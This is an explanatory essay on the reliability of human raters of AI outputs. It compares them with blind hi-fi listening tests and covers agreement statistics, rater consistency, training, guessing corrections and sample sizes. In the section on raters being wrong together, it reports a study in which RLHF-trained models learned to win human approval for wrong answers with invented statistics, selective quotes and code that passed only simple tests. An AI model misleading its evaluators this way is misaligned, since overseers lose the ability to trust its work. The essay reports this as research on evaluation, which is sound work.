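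About 30,000 professionals work through Mercor each week, according to 凤凰网's Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). It follows a writer called Katya, who had an interview with an AI about her résumé, then had to pass a background check and install monitoring software. On her first project, several hundred people wrote sample requests, ideal answers, and detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. On the next, she graded chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. The online briefing was 45 minutes after she signed the contract.

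Other projects select people more strictly. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI recruited professionals from 44 occupations to set realistic work tasks for AI models. These professionals had 14 years' experience on average. They needed at least four, and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Other specialists in each occupation then compared the models' unlabelled work with a human professional's, usually taking over an hour per comparison. The 51 lawyers in the legal study by Yang and colleagues had between 3 and 35 years' experience, and could skip tasks outside their field.

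The quiz is the only one of these requirements that resembles how audio testers screen a panel. Years of experience didn't make hi-fi reviewers consistent listeners, so experience may not make lawyers consistent raters either.

### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Raters sometimes agree by chance, especially when one verdict is much more common than the other. For example, in HealthBench, a medical test from OpenAI, physicians judged whether chatbot answers met stated criteria, such as referring emergencies correctly. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The verdict was "met" 77 percent of the time. Nearly every case had exactly two physicians, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases.

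This invented table has similar proportions:

| | Second physician: met | Second physician: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First physician: met | 66 | 11 | 77 |
| First physician: not met | 11 | 12 | 23 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

The two agree on 66 + 12 = 78 answers out of 100. But suppose both had ignored the answers and said "met" at random 77 percent of the time. They would still have agreed on about 65 answers, because $0.77^2 + 0.23^2 \approx 0.646$. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters filled. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

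$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e} = \frac{0.78-0.646}{1-0.646} \approx 0.38$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If "met" and "not met" had been equally common, the same 78 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.56.

Kappa can mislead when almost every item gets the same verdict. Suppose two raters both pass the same 96 answers out of 100, and each fails two that the other passes. They agree 96 percent of the time, but kappa is slightly below zero because chance alone would produce slightly more agreement. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports this problem with two legal raters who gave nearly everything top marks, and warns against relying on kappa alone in such cases. A study should therefore report the raw agreement, kappa and how common each verdict was.

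### How often raters agree

Agreement is highest when raters apply a narrow written rule. *InsClaimBench* (2026) had two pairs of claims experts apply insurance rules to the same files. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people decided whether a chatbot's answer broke one specified rule. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians had the harder job of judging whether AI models' answers were medically correct.

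| Study | Raters agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| *InsClaimBench* | About 91% | About 0.81 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 89% | 0.76 |
| *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* | 84% | 0.61 |

Raters agree less when they have to say which answer is better overall. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement approaching 80 percent in general chat. But *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowd workers only 63 percent of the time in HH-RLHF, the company's dataset of those workers' choices. When Wu asked 50 new crowd workers to judge pairs from the dataset, they matched the existing choices 56.1 percent of the time, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

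Professionals don't do much better. In Patwardhan and colleagues' study, specialist graders agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues report that individual lawyers agreed with the majority of their peers in 66.2 percent of judgements, though they usually saw different versions of the answers.

How ties are counted can greatly change measured agreement between raters. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas and could call a pair equal. They gave the same verdict in 44 percent of comparisons and chose opposite winners in 10 percent. Most disagreements were between someone who picked a winner and someone who called a tie.

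One expert may grade more strictly than another. In *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts graded exam answers from 0 to 10. Their grades had an average correlation of 0.70, but their weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps more heavily, was only 0.49. Differences in strictness could explain this, because they can lower kappa without lowering the correlation. In *GreekBarBench* (2025), two Greek lawyers graded AI models' bar-exam answers, and their agreement was 0.74 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance.

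*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.63 between different people's judgments of whether programs worked, even though whether a program works is a matter of fact.

Agreement can also vary between questions on the same form. Two experts who graded emotional-support answers for *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.80 on how soothing an answer was, but 0.40 on how much it endorsed the user.

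### Why physicians disagree

HealthBench is large enough to test some possible causes of disagreement among its physicians. Replacing the physicians would probably have made little difference. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how strict physicians were overall explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Physicians judging cases in their own specialty agreed no better than others, although the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty.

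The wording of the case mattered more:

| Type of case | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| Nothing uncertain | 13.2% |
| The medicine itself uncertain | 13.4% |
| Information missing or wording ambiguous | 28.0% |

Physicians can apparently agree on how a chatbot should handle a medical question that has no settled answer. They disagree more when they have to guess what the patient meant. Study designers could therefore reduce disagreement by clarifying the patient's meaning before rating begins. But the type of case explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would remain.

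An AI grader can agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. In *MeditronFO* (2026), Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 against the physicians' labels, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and the physicians scored 0.672 against one another. The score measures how well the model predicts what a physician will say, so it doesn't show that the model understands medicine better than physicians do.

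### Whether raters agree with themselves

Two raters may disagree because they want different things, or because neither answers consistently. Showing them the same pair of outputs again can show which is the case.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 percent. They chose the same answer again 74 percent of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 59 percent when they had called it "slightly better". Some of the changes may have been to a tie rather than to the other answer.

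A simple model shows what 68 percent implies. Suppose people have a settled preference for every pair, but report it correctly only with probability $r$. Their two choices match if both are right or both are wrong:

$$r^2+(1-r)^2=0.68$$

This gives $r=0.8$, so one choice in five would be a mistake. Two people with identical tastes and the same error rate would also agree with each other only 68 percent of the time. Agreement of 66 or 71 percent between professionals is therefore weak evidence that they have different standards, unless the study measures how often each professional repeats their own choices.

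Raters are more consistent on some questions than on others. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two answers were, then judged the same pairs again after a substantial delay, with the order reversed. Their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale.

HealthBench had no repeat ratings, but Borgohain and Mariathas point to an earlier study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For one borderline condition, the pathologists repeated their first diagnosis only 53 percent of the time. If physicians reading chatbot answers are similarly inconsistent, much of the unexplained disagreement may not come from differing medical opinions.

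Raters may sometimes have no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two collections of ratings in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's ratings.) One person had rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a short greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The scores may have differed because the greeting appeared beside different answers each time, but it is hard to see what a considered opinion of it would be.

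One rater scored two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0 for harmfulness, although the requests differed only in wording. Across the pairs the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7 percent of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

These inconsistencies don't necessarily cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. Leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6 percent of prompts. Age, politics and other personal characteristics barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so a tester would need repeated items to find out. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) calculates that repeats can reveal a rater's quality better than comparison with an expert's choices, especially when people are almost evenly divided.

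Asking raters to explain their choices is a poor way to test them. Wu had crowd workers choose between two answers, then sometimes showed them the rejected answer and asked why they had preferred it. The workers failed to notice 91 percent of 200 such swaps. One worker had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the worker praised it as "specific and accurate".

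Wu takes this as evidence that raters' preferences are unstable. But the workers saw only one answer when they explained their choice, so they may have forgotten which unfamiliar text they had picked. Some might have made the same choice again if they had seen both answers. The experiment is stronger evidence that a rater's explanation can be convincing without being the real reason for the choice.

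In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), raters who reread the text agreed with others more often, while those who went back and forth between the two answers agreed less. The second group may have had harder pairs, so telling raters to stop switching between answers might not help.

### Experts and ordinary readers

In Olive's 2003 study, untrained listeners were inconsistent but ranked loudspeakers in much the same order as trained listeners did. Trained and untrained raters don't always agree this way on AI outputs, and fiction is the clearest exception.

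Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked AI models and graduates of leading American creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. Twenty-eight people with the same kind of degree and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages blind, choosing which was closer to the author's style and which was better written.

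At first, the models worked only from instructions and a few examples. The researchers then trained a ChatGPT model on the complete works of each of 30 authors and repeated the comparison. For the first stage, the percentages below are converted from the published odds ratios:

| | Readers with writing degrees choosing AI | General readers choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples: closer style | 29% | 51% |
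| Instructions and examples: better writing | 27% | 57% |
| Trained on the author's books: closer style | 74% | 80% |
| Trained on the author's books: better writing | 58% | 70% |

In the first stage, the two groups disagreed about which writing was better. The general readers also agreed very little with each other, with a kappa of 0.08 for writing quality, compared with 0.41 for the readers with writing degrees. But the general readers clearly favoured the AI, whereas random choices would have pulled their result towards 50 percent.

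Clichés may explain part of the gap. The readers with degrees marked down passages that a detection program identified as AI writing, and the number of clichés accounted for about 16 percent of this effect. General readers didn't mark such passages down. Training the AI on an author's books largely removed the telltale style, and both groups then preferred the AI's writing.

Chakrabarty and colleagues used the same people as expert writers and expert readers, although nobody judged their own work. These experts may share a taste that writing programmes teach, and unlike Harman's listeners, they hadn't passed a test of the task. Neither the experts nor the general readers are simply right about which passage is better. A literary publisher might care more about the experts' opinion, while a company selling light fiction might care more about the general readers'.

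Trained and untrained people are more likely to agree when one product has a flaw that both groups notice and dislike, such as a loudspeaker that muffles voices. They may disagree when familiarity changes what people like. For example, someone who has read a thousand AI stories may be tired of a phrase that a newcomer enjoys. Before using one group in place of the other, a tester can check whether they agree by having both rate the same small sample of pairs.

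### Learning to recognise AI writing

Familiarity can also build a skill that a test can confirm. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to decide whether nonfiction articles came from a person or an AI. Of the first batch of 60, 30 came from American publications, and GPT-4o wrote the other 30 from the same titles.

Four of the freelancers rarely or never used chatbots for writing. They labelled 57 percent of the AI articles as AI, but also about 52 percent of the human ones, so they were almost guessing. Yet they rated their certainty at 4.03 out of 5 on average. Five others, who often used chatbots for writing and editing, labelled 93 percent of the AI articles as AI and about 4 percent of the human ones.

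These five went on to judge 300 articles without being trained or told which answers were right. The researchers had paraphrased some of the articles or instructed a model to make them more human. The majority verdict was wrong about only one of the 300.

The five raters who used language models had learned which words and structures the models overuse, while the non-users suspected any unusual word or neutral tone. The skill didn't carry over perfectly from one model to another. One of the five caught 97 percent of GPT-4o's articles but only 80 percent of Claude's, and another caught 17 percent of those by a newer model, o1-pro.

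The study can't prove that using chatbots created the skill, because it included only nine people and the researchers found one excellent performer before looking for others with similar habits. But all four recruits did well, so asking people about their daily habits was a useful way to find candidates. The test then confirmed their ability, which a writing qualification alone would not have done.

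Someone who recognises AI text isn't necessarily a good judge of whether it is correct or useful, and may see through a blind comparison.

### When raters are wrong together

Raters can be consistent and motivated but still wrong. Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model on human approval makes its mistakes harder to catch. They used programming problems and questions about long passages, all with known answers.

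Researchers in one study recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, gave them practice examples, and paid more for correct judgements. The readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was right, after seeing a model's choice and its argument for that choice. The programmers had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests.

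The researchers compared each model before and after training. On the reading questions, they used one reward model built from judgements on that task and another built from general votes in Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because people tended to write simple tests themselves. Training made people approve the models' answers more often, but hardly improved the answers. People accepted wrong answers much more often:

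| Training | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the first kind of training, the readers made the wrong decision 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. The model had learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotations and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the programmers' tests but failed harder ones. The programmers spent slightly longer on this code and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

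The models were small by today's standards and the time limits were short, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. When the researchers instead trained a model on whether its answers were correct, it misled people far less often.

A developer may also not notice bad ratings. In later work, Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after deliberately reversing some of the crowd workers' choices. Reversing 10 percent of the choices lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing half destroyed the information in them, so picking the highest-scoring of many answers worked no better than picking one at random. Yet the reward model's score for the chosen answer kept rising as the number of answers grew.

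Reversing choices between nearly equal answers did much more damage than reversing the same number of clear choices. People are also least consistent on close pairs, so the least reliable ratings can have a large influence on training. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* responded by using only pairs in which someone found one answer "much better". This made the data cleaner, but it reduced 821 usable judgements to 291 and left out the subtle differences that a developer might most want to learn about.

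### What training can teach

Training works best when the trainer can show that a trainee's answer is wrong. Harman did this by adding a known fault to music. With text, a trainer could change a dose in a good medical answer, remove a safety check from a program, or delete a necessary step from instructions for resetting a phone. Raters would look for the fault, find out immediately whether they were right, and move on to subtler ones.

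The exercises should include errors that sound convincing, such as a real quotation that doesn't support the claim. Practising with the rating screen, as the people in Wen and colleagues' experiment did, teaches someone how to record a judgement but not how to recognise a misleading argument. Raters also need enough time, and access to sources or a way to run the code. The tester should then test them on unfamiliar material, because someone who has learned to spot wrong doses may still miss a dangerous combination of drugs.

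Teaching raters what to like is riskier. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer brief answers and 40 prefer detailed ones. Two raters picked at random would agree about 52 percent of the time, since $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$. If a trainer marks every choice of a detailed answer as a mistake, all 100 may learn to choose the brief one. Agreement rises to 100 percent and kappa improves, but the ratings no longer reflect the 40 percent of users who still want detail.

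Some apparent differences in taste are misunderstandings, which training can legitimately fix. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each rater could apply their own meaning consistently, so repeated items wouldn't reveal the problem. The tester should ask a few raters what they took the word to mean, then replace it with a narrower question. For example, "Which answer would make it easier to decide what to do next?" makes the criterion clear without suggesting which answer to choose.

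Detailed checklists, like those Katya's colleagues wrote, are meant to turn professional judgement into something people can check, but they don't always work. Yang and colleagues had lawyers score some answers with checklists written by legal experts and compare others in pairs. When comparing pairs, the lawyers preferred the version that the researchers had designed to be better 67 percent of the time. Checklist scoring ranked that version higher only 54 percent of the time and took more than twice as long. Both versions got the same score on about three quarters of the individual criteria.

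The comparisons succeeded partly because of answer length, and the researchers' intended order may have been wrong in places. Even so, a checklist can miss much of what its authors value. It is still useful for finding out why an answer failed, which a simple preference can't show.

### Separating facts from taste

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by deciding, for each question, whether evidence could prove a rater wrong. They can check a contract to see whether a summary omits a deadline, but whether the summary's tone is too formal is mostly a matter of taste. An overall rating combines both kinds of judgment, and raters may weigh them differently.

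An overall rating may not show which model is better for a particular job. In the professional comparisons by Patwardhan and colleagues, graders judged Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the human professional's 47.6 percent of the time, the best result of any model tested. It was particularly strong on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. A company that wanted correct calculations and planned to use its own templates might have chosen GPT-5 despite its lower ranking.

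A health service comparing two chatbots that explain how to take a new medicine should have pharmacists check the doses and warnings and look for missing steps. The pharmacists should first pass a test in which they find planted errors. If they disagree about an answer, they should settle it with the official prescribing information rather than by a third vote, because two people can miss the same error.

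Patients should say which explanation they prefer. The tester should recruit the kinds of people who will use the chatbot, including older patients and those who read with difficulty, and shouldn't train them to prefer a particular style. The patients should see only answers that the pharmacists have passed, so that they don't vote for a wrong dose because the answer sounds friendly. The report should also give each chatbot's failure rate, because a chatbot that fails on every difficult question would otherwise be judged only on the easy ones.

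Raters may need to be told that someone else is checking the facts. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), people compared answers to programming questions on behalf of a described user, with instructions to ignore correctness and judge which answer would suit that user better. When an answer depends on someone's own circumstances, that person may be the best judge of it. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* preferred the answer without their personal details 41.9 percent of the time and the personalised one 38.7 percent, while AI judges with the same details chose the personalised answer much more often.

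Clarity is partly a matter of fact and partly a matter of taste. Patients can say which explanation seems clearer, and the tester can also ask them to state the dose after reading one. If a patient likes an explanation but gets the dose wrong, the explanation has a fault that a preference rating would miss.

Dividing the work also saves money. One hour of a lawyer's time at $400 costs as much as 28 hours of crowd work at $14 an hour, so it makes little sense to use the lawyer to find out which typeface or greeting people like.

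A pilot with repeated items can help a tester who can't tell which kind of question they have. If individual raters keep changing their minds, the question may be vague or the answers too similar, and the form should allow a tie. If each rater is consistent but the raters disagree, the tester should check whether they understood the question the same way and show them any relevant evidence. If they still disagree, the tester should report how many people preferred each answer and who they were, instead of training the minority to agree.

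## Deciding how many judgements are needed and correcting for guessing

A tester who has found good raters and hidden the products' names still has to decide how many answers to collect. With too few, a real difference will look like guessing. The tester also has to work out what score guessing would produce, which isn't always 50 percent.

### What a short test can miss

In an ABX test with 16 trials, testers usually required 12 correct answers before accepting that a listener had heard a difference. They chose 12 to limit the Type 1 error, which means concluding that there is a difference when there is none. For someone who guesses, all 65,536 possible sequences of 16 right and wrong answers are equally likely. Of these, 1,820 contain exactly 12 right answers, 560 contain 13, 120 contain 14, 16 contain 15, and one contains 16. The chance of passing by luck is therefore

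$$\frac{1820+560+120+16+1}{65536} \approx 0.038$$

which is under the usual limit of 5 percent.

Leventhal (1986), in *Type 1 and Type 2 Errors in the Statistical Analysis*, pointed out that such a rule can leave a very high risk of the opposite mistake. A Type 2 error means concluding that there is no difference when there is one. Suppose a listener hears just enough to be right 60 percent of the time. The chance of at least 12 correct answers is

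$$\sum_{k=12}^{16}\binom{16}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{16-k} \approx 0.167$$

The test will miss this listener's ability 83 percent of the time. Its power, the probability of finding a difference that exists, is only 17 percent. Stereophile printed part of Leventhal's table of these risks, rounded here:

| Trials | Correct answers required | Type 1 error | Type 2 error if right 60% of the time | If right 70% | If right 80% | If right 90% |
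|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12 | 4% | 83% | 55% | 20% | 2% |
| 16 | 9 | 40% | 28% | 7% | 1% | under 1% |
| 50 | 32 | 3% | 66% | 14% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 100 | 59 | 4% | 38% | 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

Even with 100 trials, a listener who answers correctly 60 percent of the time would fail the test 38 percent of the time. Lowering the pass mark in a 16-trial test from 12 to nine makes that listener much less likely to fail, but 40 percent of people who hear no difference will then pass. In his letter to Stereophile, Leventhal advised testers to decide which risks they could accept for each test, then choose the number of trials and publish both risks.

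A listener who scores 60 percent isn't necessarily almost deaf to the difference, because even moderate ability produces scores close to guessing in ABX.

### Clark's reply

Clark answered that testers like him couldn't make a Type 2 error because they never formally concluded that a difference was inaudible. They wanted to find out what people can hear. In his letter to Stereophile, he added that longer tests tire listeners, that qualified listeners are hard to find, and that one person may compare A and B over 1,000 times before giving the 16 answers.

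Leventhal replied with an example from Clark's work. In 1985, Clark and the reviewer Laurence Greenhill had published a test of a McIntosh amplifier in which Greenhill answered correctly in 10 of 16 trials. Their article described this as "confirming Clark's belief that well-designed amplifiers today differ little sonically". Leventhal also pointed out in Stereophile that Clark's statistics used the 16 answers, not the 1,000 comparisons. The extra switching may make each answer more accurate, perhaps raising a listener from 60 to 70 percent correct, but it doesn't produce more answers. A 16-trial test would still fail to detect a listener who is right 70 percent of the time more than half the time.

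Tom Nousaine, a supporter of blind testing, had a better defence of short tests. He argued in Stereophile that if differences between amplifiers are as easy to hear as reviewers say, reviewers should be right at least 90 percent of the time, and 16 trials would almost always be enough. Leventhal's figures support this. A listener who was right 90 percent of the time would score 10 or fewer out of 16 only about once in 300 tests, so Greenhill's score is strong evidence that he couldn't hear an obvious difference. But a listener who was right 60 percent of the time would score 10 or fewer in two tests out of three, so the result is almost no evidence against a subtle difference.

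Testers can also pool many listeners' answers. Atkinson gave the example of 300 people who each get 10 out of 16, which would be overwhelming evidence of an audible difference although no single score is convincing. Clark's 1987 amplifier test pooled 772 choices from 25 listeners. At the usual 5 percent limit, 410 correct answers would have counted as success, and a panel that was right 55 percent of the time would have reached that number in about 86 percent of such tests. The actual total of 399 is therefore fairly good evidence against even a modest ability shared by the whole panel. But if only two of the listeners could hear a difference, and were right 80 percent of the time, the total would probably still have fallen short of 410.

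### The 1989 amplifier test

Atkinson's test at the 1989 hi-fi show was much larger. He and Will Hammond, a biomedical researcher, tested 505 visitors in eight sessions. In each session the audience heard seven pieces of music, each played twice, and wrote down whether the amplifier had changed. The operator, hidden behind a curtain, unplugged and reconnected both amplifiers every time so that the pause would not reveal the answer.

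Random numbers decided when the amplifier would change, and Stereophile gives the outcome as 30 presentations with different amplifiers and 26 with the same one. A few people missed an answer, leaving 3,530:

| Listeners' answer | Amplifiers differed | Amplifier was the same | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Different" | 1,218 | 1,010 | 2,228 |
| "Same" | 674 | 628 | 1,302 |
| Total | 1,892 | 1,638 | 3,530 |

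The 1,218 and 628 correct answers add up to 1,846, or 52.3 percent. If each guess had an even chance of being right, guessing would produce a score this high only about three times in 1,000 (p = 0.003). Atkinson concluded that the visitors had heard a real difference.

But they said "different" 64.4 percent of the time when the amplifiers differed and 61.7 percent of the time when they were the same. This response bias towards "different" isn't surprising in enthusiasts who had queued to hear amplifiers compared.

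Atkinson first argued that the habit of answering "different" couldn't have raised the score. In a footnote in Stereophile, he wrote that anyone who gave that answer every time would get 50 percent. That would be true if the amplifiers had differed in half of the trials, but they differed in 53.6 percent. A visitor who always answered "different" would have averaged that percentage, which is higher than the audience's actual average.

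### Burstein's correction

Professor Herman Burstein calculated what the audience would have scored by guessing with its actual habits. People who say "different" 63.1 percent of the time, without hearing anything, will be right on 63.1 percent of the trials where the amplifiers differ and 36.9 percent of the others:

$$0.536 \times 0.631 + 0.464 \times 0.369 \approx 0.509$$

The observed 52.3 percent was therefore only 1.4 points above the rate expected from guessing. In his letter to Stereophile, Burstein put the probability of doing at least this well by chance at 0.056, up from 0.003 before the correction. Rich Carlson, a psychologist, independently calculated the same guessing rate in a letter printed in Stereophile's *Listening tests & statistics*.

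Atkinson admitted he had been wrong about the imbalance but kept his conclusion, since a risk of one in 18 only just misses the conventional threshold of one in 20. One in 18 is much weaker evidence than the three in 1,000 he started with, though it is fair not to treat the threshold as a strict cutoff.

A simpler way to correct for guessing is to compare how often people say "different" when there is a difference and when there isn't. Nousaine describes two other tests in which this comparison matters. In 1986 the reviewer Martin Colloms compared amplifiers, and in 1990 *Stereophile* tested green ink and other treatments meant to improve CDs, along with expensive CD players. The CD figures below come from one part of that test, in which men compared players using one piece of music:

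| Test | Said "different" when the sounds differed | Said "different" when they were the same |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifiers, Colloms, 1986 | 63% | 35% |
| Amplifiers, Stereophile, 1989 | 64% | 62% |
| CD players, Stereophile, 1990 | 71% | 68% |

The CD result looks strongest in the first column alone, but only Colloms's listeners changed their answers much when the sound changed. Nousaine dismissed Colloms's result too, in *Wishful Thinking*, but a reader, Olivier Van Cantfort, showed that Nousaine had made the wrong comparison. If the 109 "different" answers had fallen at random among the 190 trials, a split this favourable would occur only about once in 800 times. However, Colloms had discarded about a quarter of his trials because of poor conditions, and leaving out trials can create a difference that wasn't there.

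### When answers aren't independent

Burstein's calculation also treats the 3,530 answers as separate pieces of evidence. Professor Banks and a colleague, who later repeated the test at Pomona College in California, objected that each listener's habits influence all seven of their answers. In Stereophile's *An Amplifier Listening Test*, they compared counting every answer separately to letting people vote seven times in an election, and said they would have counted 505 listeners instead.

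In *A Comment on the Statistics*, Atkinson replied that if he alone got ten out of ten, common sense would count that as ten successes. He was right about one listener, provided that something like a coin toss sets the correct answer for each trial independently. A guesser would then get all ten right in one of every 1,024 ten-trial tests on average, whatever pattern the guesses followed.

The more serious problem is that about 63 people heard each presentation together, while the choice of whether to change the amplifier was randomised only 56 times. Noise from the next room, a piece that was hard to remember, or a neighbour's confident nod could have pushed many listeners towards the same answer. If the influence favoured the right answer, it would have produced dozens of correct answers at once.

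According to Stereophile, the share of people who got at least five of the seven right varied from 13 to 47 percent between sessions. If the answers had been independent, most sessions would have been within about 11 points of the overall 27 percent. The mix of "same" and "different" trials also varied, which explains some of the spread.

A standard formula estimates how many independent answers a set of related ones is worth. If $m$ people judge each item, and $\rho$ (rho) is the correlation between the answers of two people who judge the same item, then $n$ answers are worth

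$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

When $\rho$ is 0, people's answers to the same item are unrelated, and when it is 1 they are identical. Nobody published $\rho$ for the 1989 test, but even a very small value matters with 63 people in the room. If $\rho$ were 0.02, the 3,530 answers would be equivalent to about 1,600 independent ones, and Burstein's probability would rise from 0.056 to about 0.14.

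Banks and the colleague went further and concluded that the results meant nothing. They compared the whole spread of listeners' scores with the spread expected from biased guessing. Biased guessing alone would produce a spread at least this unusual 75 percent of the time. But that test is designed to detect any change in the spread, so it is poor at detecting a small general improvement. The 1989 result is best read as weak evidence that the visitors heard something.

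### A small repeat with balanced trials

For their own test, the two researchers bought the same models of amplifier and used a quiet classroom with different loudspeakers. Eight people took part, alone or in pairs, and only three were serious hi-fi enthusiasts. Each heard eight pieces of music, four with the same amplifier used twice and four with a switch from one amplifier to the other. Each possible order of the two amplifiers came up equally often.

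They also played every piece to different listeners in all four combinations: Adcom twice, VTL twice, Adcom then VTL, and VTL then Adcom. If a piece made people more likely to say "different", that would raise their scores as often as it lowered them. A listener who gave the same answer every time would score exactly four out of eight.

The listeners averaged 75 percent. One got all eight right, four got seven, and the others got six, four and two, according to Stereophile. Guessing would produce such scores less than 1 percent of the time, by the more cautious of the researchers' two calculations.

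This is good evidence that some people could tell these two amplifiers apart through these loudspeakers. The listeners mostly noticed the treble, which sounded more ragged or slightly louder from the Adcom. As in 1989, the testers had matched the levels at a single frequency, so the listeners may have heard a difference in tonal balance that an ordinary measurement would reveal. The repeat also can't explain the low scores at the show, because the researchers had changed the room, the loudspeakers and the listeners all at once. They suspected that the crowd at the show had muffled the treble.

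They concluded in Stereophile that a large sample "is not necessary, only a clean design". That holds only when the difference is easy to hear. If the same eight people had been right 55 percent of the time, a test with 64 answers would have missed the difference about six times out of seven. A balanced design removes the advantage of a guessing habit, but it can't make up for too few answers.

### Testing the best listeners again

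Atkinson and Hammond called anyone who got at least five of the seven right a "keen-eared observer", and 138 people qualified. At Burstein's chance rate of 50.9 percent, guessing alone would produce about 122. Six people got all seven right, and guessing would produce four or five.

Even so, Atkinson wrote that he was not surprised to find people from the hi-fi industry among the high scorers. In an earlier test using Clark's methods, the reviewer Michael Fremer had scored five out of five and Atkinson four out of five. Sceptics called them "lucky coins", and Atkinson objected that this was conjecture. He was right, but if all of the roughly 130 participants had guessed five times, about four would have had a perfect score.

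Testing the high scorers again can show which of them really hear a difference. Suppose that 25 of 505 people can hear it and are right 90 percent of the time, while the other 480 guess. In a balanced test with seven trials, about 24 of the skilled listeners and 109 of the guessers will get at least five right. Fewer than one in five of these high scorers would be skilled.

If everyone in that group then takes 16 new trials and has to get 12 right, nearly all the skilled listeners will pass, but only about four of the guessers will. Most of the people who passed the first round were lucky guessers, and the second round removes almost all of them because passing once by luck doesn't make a guesser more likely to pass again.

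A tester can do something similar without calling people back. Harry Lewin proposed, in a letter printed in Stereophile's *Listening tests & discerning listeners*, using some of the musical pieces to identify the good listeners, then counting only their answers to the other pieces. With seven pieces per person, this would have left very few answers, but the method is sound if the tester chooses which pieces to use for each purpose before looking at the scores.

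*Stereophile*'s 1990 test of CDs shows what happens without such a rule. Its listeners were right in 48.3 percent of 3,222 trials, and the number of high scorers was about what guessing would produce. Atkinson still declared that some of them had heard a difference. The published analysis also picked out groups such as men who compared CD players using one piece of music. Searching through enough combinations of sex, product and music will turn up a high score by chance.

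### How many comparisons an AI study needs

When raters choose between two AI systems' answers, the tester wants to know whether the win rate differs from 50 percent. In an ABX test only a high score counts as success, but here either system might be better, so the test has to guard against a lucky result in both directions. To keep the Type 1 error at 5 percent and have 80 percent power to detect a true win rate $w$, the number of independent comparisons is approximately

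$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{w(1-w)}}{w-0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 sets the Type 1 error and the 0.84 sets the power.

| True win rate | Independent comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 194 |
| 70% | about 47 |
| 75% | about 29 |

Halving the lead over 50 percent roughly quadruples the number of judgements needed. Developers often compare successive versions of one model, and a win rate of 55 percent may be a worthwhile improvement. A study with 100 comparisons would detect it only about one time in six.

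A win rate of 52 percent in that study wouldn't show that the two versions are equally good. The 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 42 to 62 percent, so either version could be clearly better. Clark and Greenhill had the same problem when they treated 10 out of 16 as support for the view that amplifiers hardly differ.

### Several raters for each prompt

Many studies show each prompt, the request given to the AI systems, to several raters. The large number of judgements can make the evidence look stronger than it is, because people who read the same two answers tend to agree, as do listeners who hear the same presentation of an amplifier.

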